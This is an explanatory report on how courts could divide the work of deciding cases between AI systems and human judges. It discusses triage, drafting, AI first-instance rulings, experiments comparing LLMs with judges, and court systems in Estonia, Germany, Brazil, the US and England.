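# Dividing the work of judging between AI systems and human judges

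## What does deciding a case involve, and how can the work be divided with a machine?

Adjudication means deciding a dispute by finding the facts, applying the law to them and giving a binding result. Courts, tribunals and arbitrators all do this. Tribunals usually handle a single subject, such as benefits or immigration, and the parties to a dispute appoint arbitrators by agreement. Until recently people did all of the thinking, but AI tools are starting to do a small part of it. *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution*, a legal review centred on Europe, cites a Council of Europe count of 125 AI and "cyberjustice" tools in use or being tested in European justice systems.

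Hybrid adjudication is any arrangement in which an AI system and a human each do part of the work of deciding a case. The AI system is now often a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read case files and write reasoned rulings. Courts also use older systems that follow rules written by programmers or score cases statistically.

Human judges have faults too. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, describes them as famously inconsistent, both with one another and with themselves, depending on whether they are tired, hungry or overworked. One study Crootof cites found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Judges are also expensive and few, so people have to wait for their cases to be decided.

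### One small claim from filing to appeal

A garage repairs a car for a driver who lives in another EU country. The driver refuses to pay the 900-euro bill, saying that the fault came back within a week. The garage can use the European Small Claims Procedure, a mostly written procedure for cross-border claims of up to 5,000 euros. The European e-Justice Portal's *Small claims* page sets out the procedure's steps and time limits.

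Intake comes first. The garage fills in a standard form, attaches the invoice and sends both to the court, where somebody checks that nothing is missing. Software can do most of this. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a presentation by Lauri from the Estonian justice ministry, describes AI that checks filings for gaps and inconsistencies before they reach a judge. But the court may also dismiss a claim at this stage as clearly unfounded, and a machine with that power would be deciding cases.

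The court then has 14 days to send the papers to the driver, who has 30 days to answer. Once the answer arrives, the court has another 30 days to give judgment, ask for more detail in writing or call a hearing. Choosing among these is routing, and a machine could either recommend a route or pick one itself. The route matters to a driver with a good defence but a badly written answer, who may need a hearing to explain the defence.

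Fact-finding means working out what the two sides agreed, what the garage did and why the fault returned. An AI system can pull dates and sums out of invoices and messages, put them in order and transcribe a hearing. The speech recogniser in Estonian courts is about 92% accurate, and clerks correct the text. It is harder to hand over the decision about whom to believe when the documents are inconclusive, though in a written procedure the judge has little more information than the machine would.

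Legal analysis determines what follows from those facts, such as whether a repair that fails within a week breaches the contract, and whether the driver can withhold the whole price or only part of it. An LLM can find the relevant provisions and propose an answer. Crootof recounts an experiment that shows why turning law into fixed code is not straightforward. Groups of programmers had to automate the enforcement of New York speed limits. For the same driving, those told to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, while those told to follow its intent issued 1.5. The programmers disagreed about how far over the limit counts as a violation, how much sensor error to allow, and whether to treat several violations close together as one.

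The next step is to decide the result, which here is 900 euros, nothing or some sum in between, and to write the reasons. These tell the loser why they lost and give a higher court something to check. An LLM can produce the result and the reasons together. National law determines whether the loser can appeal. If so, a machine could summarise the record for the appeal judge or compare the ruling with similar ones.

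### Four ways to divide the work

Courts could hand any one of these steps to a machine and keep the rest, but the proposals and trials fall into four arrangements. These differ in who acts first, who makes the final decision, what prompts a human to step in, and what happens if nobody acts.

In *triage*, AI sorts incoming cases by type, urgency or difficulty and assigns them to different procedural tracks. A judge still decides each case, but the sorting largely determines how much time the judge spends on it. In *draft and sign-off*, AI writes a proposed ruling and a human judge approves, changes or rejects it. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator works this way, and US magistrate judges do something similar without AI when they write recommendations for district judges.

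*AI first instance* goes further, because the AI's ruling binds the parties unless one of them takes it to a human. If the driver loses and lets the deadline pass, the driver owes 900 euros even though no judge has looked at the case. In an *AI second opinion*, a human judge works out the ruling, which is compared with an AI assessment to flag possible errors, either before or after the court issues it.

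| Arrangement | Who moves first | Who has the last word | What brings a human in | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully human | Judge | Judge, or appeal judge | The filing | The claim waits |
| Triage | AI, on the track only | Judge | The filing, but the track sets when and how closely | The case stays on its track |
| Draft and sign-off | AI | Judge | Every draft needs a signature | There is no ruling |
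| AI first instance | AI | A human if a party appeals, otherwise the AI | A party's appeal | The AI's ruling becomes final |
| AI second opinion | Judge | Judge | The filing, then any flag | The human ruling stands |

Legal writers often classify these arrangements differently. Dymitruk (2025), in *AI-Based Automation of the European Small Claims Procedure*, separates full automation, where the system's output binds the parties, from semi-automation, where a judge keeps the final decision. In semi-automation, the system can either hint at an answer before the judge has decided or evaluate the judge's reasoning afterwards, pointing out overlooked case law, missed evidence or contradictions. Draft and sign-off is a form of hint, and the second opinion, in its usual form, is a form of evaluation.

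Two of Dymitruk's points complicate the table. Full automation can cover a single procedural decision as well as a whole judgment, so a triage system that nobody reviews is fully automated for that step, even though a judge later decides the claim. Hints can also turn into what Dymitruk calls "quasi-automation", where the judge formally decides but in practice approves whatever the system proposes. Such a court is nominally using draft and sign-off but is closer to AI first instance, possibly without the easy appeal. Dymitruk also raises the idea of turning the European procedure into an automated "zero instance", a quick machine ruling that consenting parties try before anything else.

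The arrangements can also be used in sequence. Crootof notes that an AI could make the first assessment and a human judge with an AI assistant could hear the appeal. This raises the question of how independent the judge's review would be.

### Estonia's "robot judge"

The best-known example of an AI deciding cases at first instance, Estonia's "robot judge", never existed. Wired's *Can AI Be A Fair Judge In Court?* (March 2019) reported that the justice ministry had asked Ott Velsberg, the country's chief data officer, to design it for small claims under 7,000 euros. Under the reported plan, parties would upload their documents, the software would decide, and the loser could appeal to a human judge. A pilot would start with contract disputes.

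The World Economic Forum repeated the story within days in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). *Your Honor, AI*, in Harvard International Review, later went further, stating as fact that Estonia had "developed and piloted" the software. Crootof's essay also opens with the plan.

In February 2022 the Estonian Ministry of Justice published a denial, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, in which it called the Wired article misleading and said that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project, or even the ambition. The public sector did have a plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for undisputed debts that accounted for about half of all civil cases. The story probably grew out of this plan. Kalamees and Sein (2020) had already examined a suggestion made in Estonia to hand that procedure over entirely to computers, including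 AI.

Estonia's order for payment already has the structure of AI deciding cases at first instance, but with much simpler technology. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026), part of an Oxford survey of AI in justice systems, a creditor applies online for up to 8,000 euros, and software generates the order from the information the parties supply. Humans check that the court has jurisdiction and that the debtor received the papers. The order is then enforceable like a judgment. A debtor with a real objection can stop the process, but must act to do so.

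That default has since caused trouble. ERR News reported in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* that judges had concluded the procedure does not suit consumer credit. The law requires a court to check whether the lender lent responsibly, which is impossible in a procedure without evidence. "We're just creating more debtors," said Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court. The courts agreed to stop processing such claims for the time being. The problem was the procedure, not a software malfunction, because it relied on debtors to object and gave the court no way to check the loan itself when they stayed silent.

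Estonia now plans to use AI at other stages of the process. Lauri says AI can do tasks such as responsible-lending checks before a filing reaches a judge, and names writing first drafts of judgments as a next step. The national plan for the courts up to 2030 leaves judges with final responsibility, so AI would triage filings and draft judgments for judges to sign off.

### Cyborg justice and lock-in

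Crootof took the Estonian report as one sign among many that courts would mix human and machine judgment, and called the result "cyborg justice". Machines offer speed and consistency, people can bend a rule when a case is unusual, and a judge freed from routine work may have more time to think. Crootof doubted that the mix would reliably combine these strengths. A judge who trusts the system too much will fall into automation bias, accepting its output without adequate checking, and will lose skills through disuse. Too little trust makes the system a waste of money, and if judges follow it on some days and ignore it on others, outcomes may become less predictable than with no machine.

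Common law, the tradition in which past rulings bind later courts, changes over decades as judges reinterpret old cases and new judges replace old ones. In the more original part of the essay, Crootof argues that writing legal rules into software slows this change because the code is costly to alter, few people see it, and a system trained on past rulings reproduces past attitudes. She calls this "technological-legal lock-in".

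Crootof argues that a human in the loop may not notice when the law has fallen behind society's views. Hybrid systems reserve human discretion for outliers, but when views shift, the unfair results appear in ordinary cases, where nobody is looking for a reason to override the machine. She grants that locking in rules this way can be useful, since a society may want to make certain rules hard to change, as it does with a constitution. But she worries about who will choose those rules, since it may well be the company that sells the software.

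Some of Crootof's argument is out of date. Crootof wrote about systems that could not give reasons as a judge does, but LLMs can write them. An LLM can also apply a new statute given to it without retraining, so it need not be limited to the statutes that existed when it was trained. The rest of the argument holds up better. Two hundred judges will read the law in slightly different ways, and those differences help the law change. If every ruling relied on the same model, much of that variety would be lost.

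### Delay, accountability and error

The simplest measure of how well an arrangement works is delay, the time from filing to a final result, including any appeal. If everyone in the repair case uses the full time allowed and there is no hearing, judgment comes after about 74 days. The driver has 30 of those days to write an answer, so even a machine that worked instantly could save at most 44.

Accountability covers who has to give reasons for a ruling, who can correct it and who bears the consequences if it is wrong. Hybrid systems make all three less clear. Crootof warns that the human may become a figurehead, or a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

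In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) distinguishes three things that people tend to confuse. Inconsistency is the chance that two judges would decide the same case differently. Indeterminacy is the share of cases in which the law does not require any one result. Error is the share of cases in which the judge's decision conflicts with the result the law requires. Error is the hardest to measure, because lawyers often disagree about the right answer.

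Even inconsistency is difficult to observe, since normally only one judge decides each case. Two judges who each find for the claimant half the time might agree in every case or in none. Fischman shows how little can be inferred from such rates by using the US Supreme Court, where all the justices vote on the same cases. From 2000 to 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Based on those rates alone, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% of cases (the difference between the rates) to 91% (their sum). They actually disagreed in 41%.

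Agreement does not prove accuracy, because two judges who get every case wrong in the same way will always agree. If a judge and an AI system have correlated errors, meaning that both tend to make the same mistakes in the same cases, they can also agree on wrong answers, which makes one a poor check on the other.

Still, if every case has one right answer, disagreement among judges implies a minimum error rate. Fischman imagines a court of seven judges who receive similar cases at random and rule for the claimant at rates of 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 50 and 60%. The error rate is lowest if the correct rate is the median, 30%. The judges' rates differ from 30% by about 13 percentage points on average, so at least about 13% of rulings are wrong. If instead none of the seven ever errs, the law must be indeterminate in at least half the cases, because the highest and lowest rates are 50 points apart.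 The data don't show which of these views is right, but they do rule out a court with both little error and little indeterminacy.

Anyone who wants a single error rate must therefore use proxies. The most common is the reversal rate, the share of appealed rulings that a higher court overturns. It leaves out everyone who had a good case but did not appeal, and it treats the higher court as correct by definition.

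Agreement with a panel of experts avoids the first problem. But the experts usually work from simplified files, without hearing argument and without anyone's money or liberty at stake, and they disagree with one another. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in *Veterans' Benefits*, a 2002 report on disability claims, that equally competent adjudicators could review the same evidence and reach different decisions.

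The US Board of Veterans' Appeals shows how widely internal review scores and appeal outcomes can differ as proxies for the quality of rulings. For nearly 15 years, its staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10% of draft rulings. *Quality review of mass adjudication* studied this programme across almost 600,000 cases. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018. In a Stanford University release reprinted by Medical Xpress (2019), Ames, a co-author of the study, called the figure "an essentially arbitrary number" that glossed over quality problems. In 2002, GAO had found that the court above the Board granted benefits or sent decisions back in more than half of appeals. But GAO also thought the Board's internal score at the time was too low, because the Board counted formatting faults that would never lead to a reversal.

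Later outcomes are the third proxy. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court can later see whether the defendant turns up. Nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done, so this measure covers only decisions to release. It is almost useless for the 900-euro repair bill, because that dispute is about what happened in the garage and no later event is likely to settle it.

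## How well do AI systems decide cases on their own, and how do they go wrong?

Court statistics don't show how often judges decide cases wrongly, so some of the most useful tests of AI judging reuse experiments designed for human judges. Researchers write one case file, change a detail or two between versions, and give each version to several judges. The rulings show which details affected the decisions. Researchers can then give the same file to an LLM.

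### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016) based such an experiment on a real appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted an army chief of aiding war crimes by supporting the forces that committed them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Thirty-one US federal judges read the file and had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

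Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that the law does not require specific direction, which supported the conviction, and the other half received a ruling that it does. Neither precedent was strictly binding, but judges who stick closely to the law would normally follow the one they were given. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the defendant, who either was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal and regretted nothing. His attitude after the war should have made little or no difference to the legal point. The researchers later gave the same task to 91 law students.

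In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's most advanced model when they began, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The full file was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent.

The groups differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. Across all four versions, the defendant's character had a statistically significant effect on the judges, and the precedent did not. For the students and GPT-4o, only the precedent had a significant effect. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o is a "formalist", meaning that it applies the legal rule and nothing else, while the judges behaved more like "realists", who also consider whether the outcome seems right.

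GPT-4o followed precedent less closely than that label suggests. It upheld 49 of 50 convictions when the precedent supported them, but also about three-quarters when the precedent supported reversal. Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards upholding, since appeal courts usually do so. The human results are also shaky, because 31 judges across four versions of the case is a small sample. When the defendant was sympathetic, judges were more likely to uphold the conviction if the precedent supported reversal than if it supported upholding, which may just be chance.

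Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, though it seems to have affected the judges' rulings. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen, which GPT-4o never did.

Posner and Saran tried several ways of making GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges take sympathy into account, it mentioned the defendant's good conduct but dismissed it. When they told it to decide as a realist, it upheld the conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the existing rule. Instructions alone may not be enough to make an AI judge show mercy in unusual cases.

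The pair then reran the experiment with other models, at different settings for output randomness. In 12 of 14 reruns, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy at both settings. GPT-4.1 was the exception. At one setting it tended to rule against the precedent, and at the other it followed the precedent but also reacted to sympathy.

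### A car accident and a cap on damages

War crimes appeals are rare, so a second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 US federal judges to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A severely injured passenger had sued her friend, the driver. The court had valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law let her recover all of it, while Kansas law capped the award at $250,000.

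In some versions, the case was before a court in Wyoming, which follows a clear rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. In the others, it was before a court in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, though South Dakota precedents point to the state where both parties lived at the time. The accident always happened in one state and the parties always lived in the other, so the two approaches gave opposite answers. Klerman and Spamann again varied which party was more sympathetic.

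In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to GPT-5 in 200 runs and to seven other models. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models.

| Decider | Followed the law | Pattern in the errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | More under the standard |
| GPT-4o | 90% | All under the standard |
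| o4-mini | 79% | Varied with the state of the accident |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% | More under the standard, and avoided the cap |
| Federal judges | 52% | More under the standard, and seemed to avoid the cap |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | Avoided the cap |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | Always wrong under the rule, never under the standard |

The judges were right only 52% of the time, but 26 of their 29 errors came from the 48 judges, out of 61, who had a South Dakota version. Posner and Saran doubt that all of these were really errors. South Dakota's standard lists several connections to consider, including the place of the accident, and a judge could reasonably give that one more weight. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of 13 judges got the answer right.

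The experiment is better evidence that judges disagree. In the four South Dakota versions, judges who had read identical files split 7 to 6, 8 to 4, 9 to 3 and 9 to 2. Two judges picked at random from the same group would disagree about 45% of the time, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Fischman calls this inconsistency, and it can be measured directly here because many judges decided the same case. Real rulings are probably more consistent, because the judges in the experiment had only 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to talk to.

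GPT-5's perfect score also has limits. Running one model 200 times is more like asking one person 200 times than asking 200 judges. And in both experiments the facts were already settled, so neither tested whether a model can decide whom to believe, which could be the only question in the dispute over the 900-euro car repair.

### Is it a fault to follow the law too strictly?

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. The law required it in 46% of their files, but only 31% of the judges applied it. The difference is not statistically significant, though two of the Wyoming judges openly used a "public policy" exception to avoid the cap. GPT-5 applied the cap whenever the law required it.

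Klerman and Spamann ran their experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. So the judges who resisted the cap resisted a rule that Kansas soon dropped, while a model that followed the old law perfectly would have enforced it until the change. This is roughly what worries Crootof, who fears that automation will slow the law's development. But the change came from the state's highest court, and strict judging in the lower courts would not have prevented it.

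Posner and Saran think GPT-4o's strictness probably makes it worse at judging than professional judges, because law students are strict in the same way. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" at an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

This argument isn't very convincing. Experienced judges are surely better than students at much of the job, such as questioning witnesses or spotting a weak argument, but that doesn't mean they are right to go easier on a war crimes defendant because he is likeable.

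Bending the law can also do harm. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee, but many also considered how serious the crime was. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that relying on a statistical model's predictions could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Strictness seems most attractive where the rule is clear and most people accept it. Posner and Saran come close to this view, since they can imagine AI deciding low-stakes disputes that depend on mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges.

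### Writing a judgment in Poland

Besides choosing between two outcomes, a judge has to find the relevant law and justify the result. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, tests these skills in its entrance exam. Candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment.

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the 2025 exam under the same time limits as the human candidates, and the official jury marked the judgments. The models could search a database of legislation, commentary and past rulings, while the candidates had to rely on memory.

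In the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 40%, mainly because it ran out of time after answering only 30 questions, 20 of them correctly. All three failed the written judgment, where the pass mark was 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 30 and Bielik 8. None earned any of the 30 points for using the right legal provisions.

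The jury thought Claude had reached a largely correct result but had justified it badly, with contradictions and citations of articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1's judgment looked the most like a real one, but it confused the content of a bid with the documents supporting it and so, in the jury's words, "invented a problem not present in the case". The jury also criticised how both models had assessed the evidence.

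Some of these faults are much easier to catch than others. Anyone with a copy of the statute can check whether an article exists. But a reviewer has to redo part of the analysis to notice that a real article is irrelevant to the dispute, or that a document does not prove what it is cited for. Even the jury thought at first glance that the judgments looked legally sound, which is worrying for any court where a busy judge signs AI drafts.

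Using another AI to check the work did not help. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis and asked it to grade the same three judgments. It gave them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for each judgment's use of legal provisions.

The models did much better on narrow tasks. Karp and colleagues had them pull out details such as filing dates, fees and whether a representative had filed the appeal, and GPT-4.1 was about 98% accurate across 101 cases.

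The exam is weak evidence about what AI can do now. It tested three models from 2025 on one written case, and the researchers' software split the work into many small steps, which may have caused some of the incoherence. GPT-4.1, which did best on the exam, tied for last in the car accident experiment, where GPT-5 made no errors, so a newer model might well pass.

### The better advocate and the order of arguments

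A judge should listen to both sides and be open to persuasion, but the result should not depend too much on who has the better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how LLMs handle this balance. Four LLMs acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments for 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Twenty LLM set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason, decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Three of the four advocate models also served as judges.

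Each advocate argued both sides of every dispute, so each should have won about half the time if the quality of the arguments made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate is from 50%. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of *n* cases against each other, it is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100, the score is 0.25.

The advocates' skill affected the outcomes in every set-up. On average across all pairs, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and 90% of the time. The large commercial models were generally among the harder ones to sway.

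It is hard to say whether this is too much, because Suttle and Lillis chose hard cases, where good arguments ought to matter, and did not try the same arguments on human judges. They did ask two law graduates to compare pairs of arguments, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180. A low persuadability score is not always good. One version of GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest score, apparently because it could not distinguish strong arguments from weak ones and was often close to guessing.

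The effect of order is harder to defend, because which side's argument comes first should make no legal difference. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order in a subset of the trials and measured how often the winner changed. The rate ranged from 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 58% for that same version of GPT-5-nano, with GPT-5.1 at 14 to 17% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 to 18%. Some of this is ordinary randomness. Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from its usual answer in 8 to 11% of runs even with no arguments to read, so the order may have had little effect on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3 to 5%, so the order clearly affected it.

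A court could make use of this weakness by running every case in both orders and sending it to a judge if the result changes. Posner would probably approve, since he wants humans to decide close cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often reversed its own rulings when challenged. When Suttle and Lillis presented an opposing argument as a reply to its ruling, it switched sides in 55 to 66% of trials, compared with 11 to 18% when they showed it only the argument and didn't mention the ruling. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in only 6 to 11% of trials when the argument was presented as a reply. With some models, a court should therefore be careful about letting the losing party argue with the AI after it has ruled.

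### Scattered and repeated errors

GPT-4.1 and the federal judges scored almost the same in the car accident experiment, 50% and 52%, but they went wrong in different ways. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where the parties lived, which was right in every South Dakota file and wrong in every Wyoming file. The judges disagreed with one another in six of the eight versions, so the result in those versions depended on which judge had the file.

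If an AI system wrongly assumes that a customer who drives a car away from the garage has accepted the repair, every customer who does so will lose. If only some human judges make the same mistake, some customers will lose and others will win. That is unfair in a different way, because people with the same case get different results.

A repeated error can do more damage, but it is easier to fix once somebody finds it. A court can test a model on prepared cases before using it, and a handful of Wyoming files would have exposed GPT-4.1's problem. Without such a test, a repeated error may go unnoticed, because if every driver loses, no conflicting rulings will make anyone suspicious. Asking the same model again doesn't help either, whereas two human judges on a panel of three can outvote a colleague who has made a mistake.

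Human judges can also err in the same direction, though. In the South Dakota versions where the law called for the cap, 17 of 23 judges refused to apply it, so a panel would probably have got it wrong too. Judges and AI systems can also make the same mistake. The driver in the experiment had moved to another state after the accident, and 14 of the 26 judges who got a South Dakota version wrong mistakenly relied on where the parties lived after the move. GPT-4o did the same in 12 of the 21 wrong rulings that Posner and Saran examined, so a judge checking its work could easily have missed its most common mistake.

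## What happens when AI sorts cases and decides which of them a judge hears in full?

Court clerks sorted cases long before AI. When software does the sorting, it first reads features from the case file, such as the sum claimed or whether the defendant has answered. It then assigns a category, such as "undisputed debt", or a score, such as a 90% chance that the claim will succeed. A threshold or a set of rules converts the category or score into a procedural track, which determines how much human attention the case gets. That might be twenty minutes with a template or half a day hearing witnesses.

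Suppose the driver in the car repair case answers the garage's claim with two confused lines about the fault coming back. The software could label this "no real defence" and assign the case to a track without a hearing. A judge still decides the case, but the file contains a clear invoice and two unclear lines, so the garage will probably win. By choosing the track, the software has largely settled the result without ruling on the case. Delay can have the same effect, since a tenant who wins only after being evicted gains little from the ruling.

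### When is a full hearing worth its cost?

A simple rule weighs the harm from extra mistakes against the cost of avoiding them. Let *p* be the probability that the short track produces a wrong ruling, including whatever checking a judge does there, and *h* the probability that a full human hearing does. *L* is the loss from a wrong ruling and *c* the extra cost of the full hearing. The court should hold the full hearing when

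*p*·*L* > *h*·*L* + *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*p* − *h*).

If the short track is wrong 15% of the time, a full hearing is wrong 10% of the time and the hearing costs an extra 200 euros, the threshold is 200 / 0.05 = 4,000 euros. If the loss in the repair dispute is the 900 euros at stake, it falls well below that threshold, and the expected cost is 135 euros on the short track and 290 euros with a full hearing. But *L* need not equal the sum in dispute, because losing a home or a disability payment harms a person by more than the monthly amount. Somebody has to choose *L*, and that choice is a policy decision even if the number is stored as a software setting.

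The rule is very sensitive to mistakes about *p*, because it depends on the small gap between *p* and *h*. In the table, *h* stays at 10% and *c* at 200 euros.

| Short-track error rate the court assumes | Loss above which it holds a full hearing |
|---|---|
| 15% (the true rate) | €4,000 |
| 13% | €6,667 |
| 12% | €10,000 |
| 11% | €20,000 |
| 10% or less | Never |

A court that believes the rate is 12% will send a case with 8,000 euros at stake to the short track, because it expects that to cost 960 euros and a hearing to cost 1,000. The short track actually costs 1,200 euros on average, so the court loses 200 euros per case while believing it saves 40.

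An accurate average can mislead as well. Suppose the error rate on the short track is 13% when both sides write clearly and 33% when one side does not, and that one case in ten is unclear. The average is still 15%, but the threshold for the unclear cases drops to about 870 euros, so the driver should get a hearing after all.

Computer scientists study the same choice under the name "learning to defer". Older methods had a classifier hand over the items it was least sure about. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, instead trained the model to consider how well the human would do on each item. In the routing rule, *p* and *h* both vary from case to case, and a case should go to a person when the person's advantage is large enough to justify the cost. These cases can differ from the ones that look hardest. In the car accident experiment, federal judges made most of their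 errors under South Dakota's loose standard, where GPT-5 made none, so sending judges every case that looks difficult could add mistakes.

Courts would struggle to apply the method properly because it needs examples in which both the right answer and the human's answer are known. Madras and colleagues simulated their human decision-makers. A court has real judges, but it can check their answers only against appeals and expert panels, which are imperfect proxies for the right answers.

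### Diesel appeals in Stuttgart

OLGA, a German system, is an example of triage in a busy court. Car buyers sued Volkswagen, Mercedes and others over software that allegedly reduced nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests, and almost every first ruling led to an appeal. In 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had four panels of judges to handle more than 13,000 pending diesel appeals, and hundreds more arrived each month (Spoenle, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*).

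Law firms built the files from templates, and an appeal document could exceed 180 pages but differ from the next in only a few facts. OLGA reads the original judgment, the grounds of appeal and the reply, and extracts details such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer recalled the car. Judges chose these details and defined the categories, and they can see where in the file OLGA found each detail. In quite a few cases OLGA finds several or contradictory values for a detail and cannot assign a category, so a judge sorts the case by hand.

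Judges can then filter the appeals and work through similar ones together. A presiding judge might schedule a day of cases involving the same engine and the same lawyers. For appeals that a panel rejects without a hearing, OLGA adds the purchase price, the date and the mileage to a template the judges have written.

In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that buyers could claim 5 to 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not meant to deceive them. But a buyer gets nothing if the benefit from driving the car plus its remaining value exceeds the price paid. For example, a buyer who paid 30,000 euros, has had 19,000 euros' worth of driving and still owns a car worth 12,000 has no damage left to claim. The project team therefore set out to have OLGA look up each car's value in a commercial database, do the calculation and pick out the "no damage" cases, which the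 judges could reject without a hearing. In 2024 each panel tested the procedure on up to 100 older cases, asking the parties for missing data, and the court then gradually extended it to all pending appeals.

Spoenle argues that OLGA does not interfere with decisions, because judges check the results and rule independently. But once the formula is fixed, the mileage and the database value nearly determine who gets a hearing and who gets paid. The safeguards are better than those in most triage systems. German procedure requires the panel to be unanimous and to warn the appellant before it rejects an appeal without a hearing, so a buyer can point out that the mileage is wrong or that the car is worth less than its database value.

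It is harder to say how much time OLGA saved. More than 28,000 appeals were filed, and fewer than 5,000 remained in autumn 2025. Spoenle gives OLGA some of the credit, but the backlog would have shrunk anyway, because the Federal Court had settled the main legal question and the wave of diesel claims was ending. In Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), a state parliament record, the justice ministry relied on judges' estimates and gave no measured hours. The judges thought OLGA considerably reduced the time needed to grasp a dispute, and that clearing the backlog without it would take many years. IBM, which built OLGA, has claimed that AI can cut case processing time by over 50% in some courts. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) repeats this figure without naming the courts.

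The ministry has limited its use of AI to sorting and preparation. In *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Justiz Baden-Württemberg* (Karrais and Weinmann, 2025), two members of the state parliament asked about systems that propose decisions with reasons, and the ministry replied that it was not pursuing any. By then the appeal court in Karlsruhe was also using OLGA.

### Appeals in Brazil and disability claims in the United States

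Brazil has the highest litigation rate in the world, according to Ferrari and colleagues. They class "case routing" as court management, but they class triaging urgent matters and spotting repetitive legal issues as core judicial functions, which suggests that the two categories are hard to separate.

The sorting done by VICTOR, a system that Brazil's Supreme Court began developing with the University of Brasília in 2018, is judicial work. The court hears certain constitutional appeals only if they raise an issue of general importance. Once it has ruled on such an issue, lower courts apply the ruling to other appeals that raise it. VICTOR reads incoming appeals and matches them to these issues. A wrong match could therefore lead a court to decide an appeal using a ruling on a different issue, unless a judge or the appellant's lawyer notices the mistake. The court's president at the time said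 that the software did in five seconds what took staff about 45 minutes. That comparison covers only the sorting, so it is weak evidence of how much sooner anyone got a ruling. Brazil has since adopted national rules for court AI in Resolution 615.

The US Social Security Administration's fast track, called Quick Disability Determination, avoids much of this danger. A statistical model picks out new claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be easy to obtain, and an examiner looks at these first. Any claim the examiner cannot approve in full returns to the ordinary process, so nobody loses a case on the fast track.

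In a trial in New England, the model selected just under 3% of new claims. When the agency announced in 2007 that it would extend the process nationwide, it reported that examiners had decided 97% of the selected claims within 21 days, and in 11 days on average. Those were the easiest claims, so the same speed could not be expected for others. But the design is good because a routing mistake cannot take away a hearing the claimant would otherwise have had. It can still lead to an award the claimant should not have received, or leave a seriously ill person waiting as long as everybody else.

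### Which Crown Court cases are ready for trial?

In England, the government wants AI to help decide when a court hears a case. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,200 cases waiting at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*. In February 2026, ministers announced pilots of a scheduling tool at Preston and Isleworth (UK Parliament, *Court Modernisation*, 2026). The tool, which New Law Journal identifies as J-AI, draws on technology from the National Health Service and gives staff better estimates of how long cases will take.

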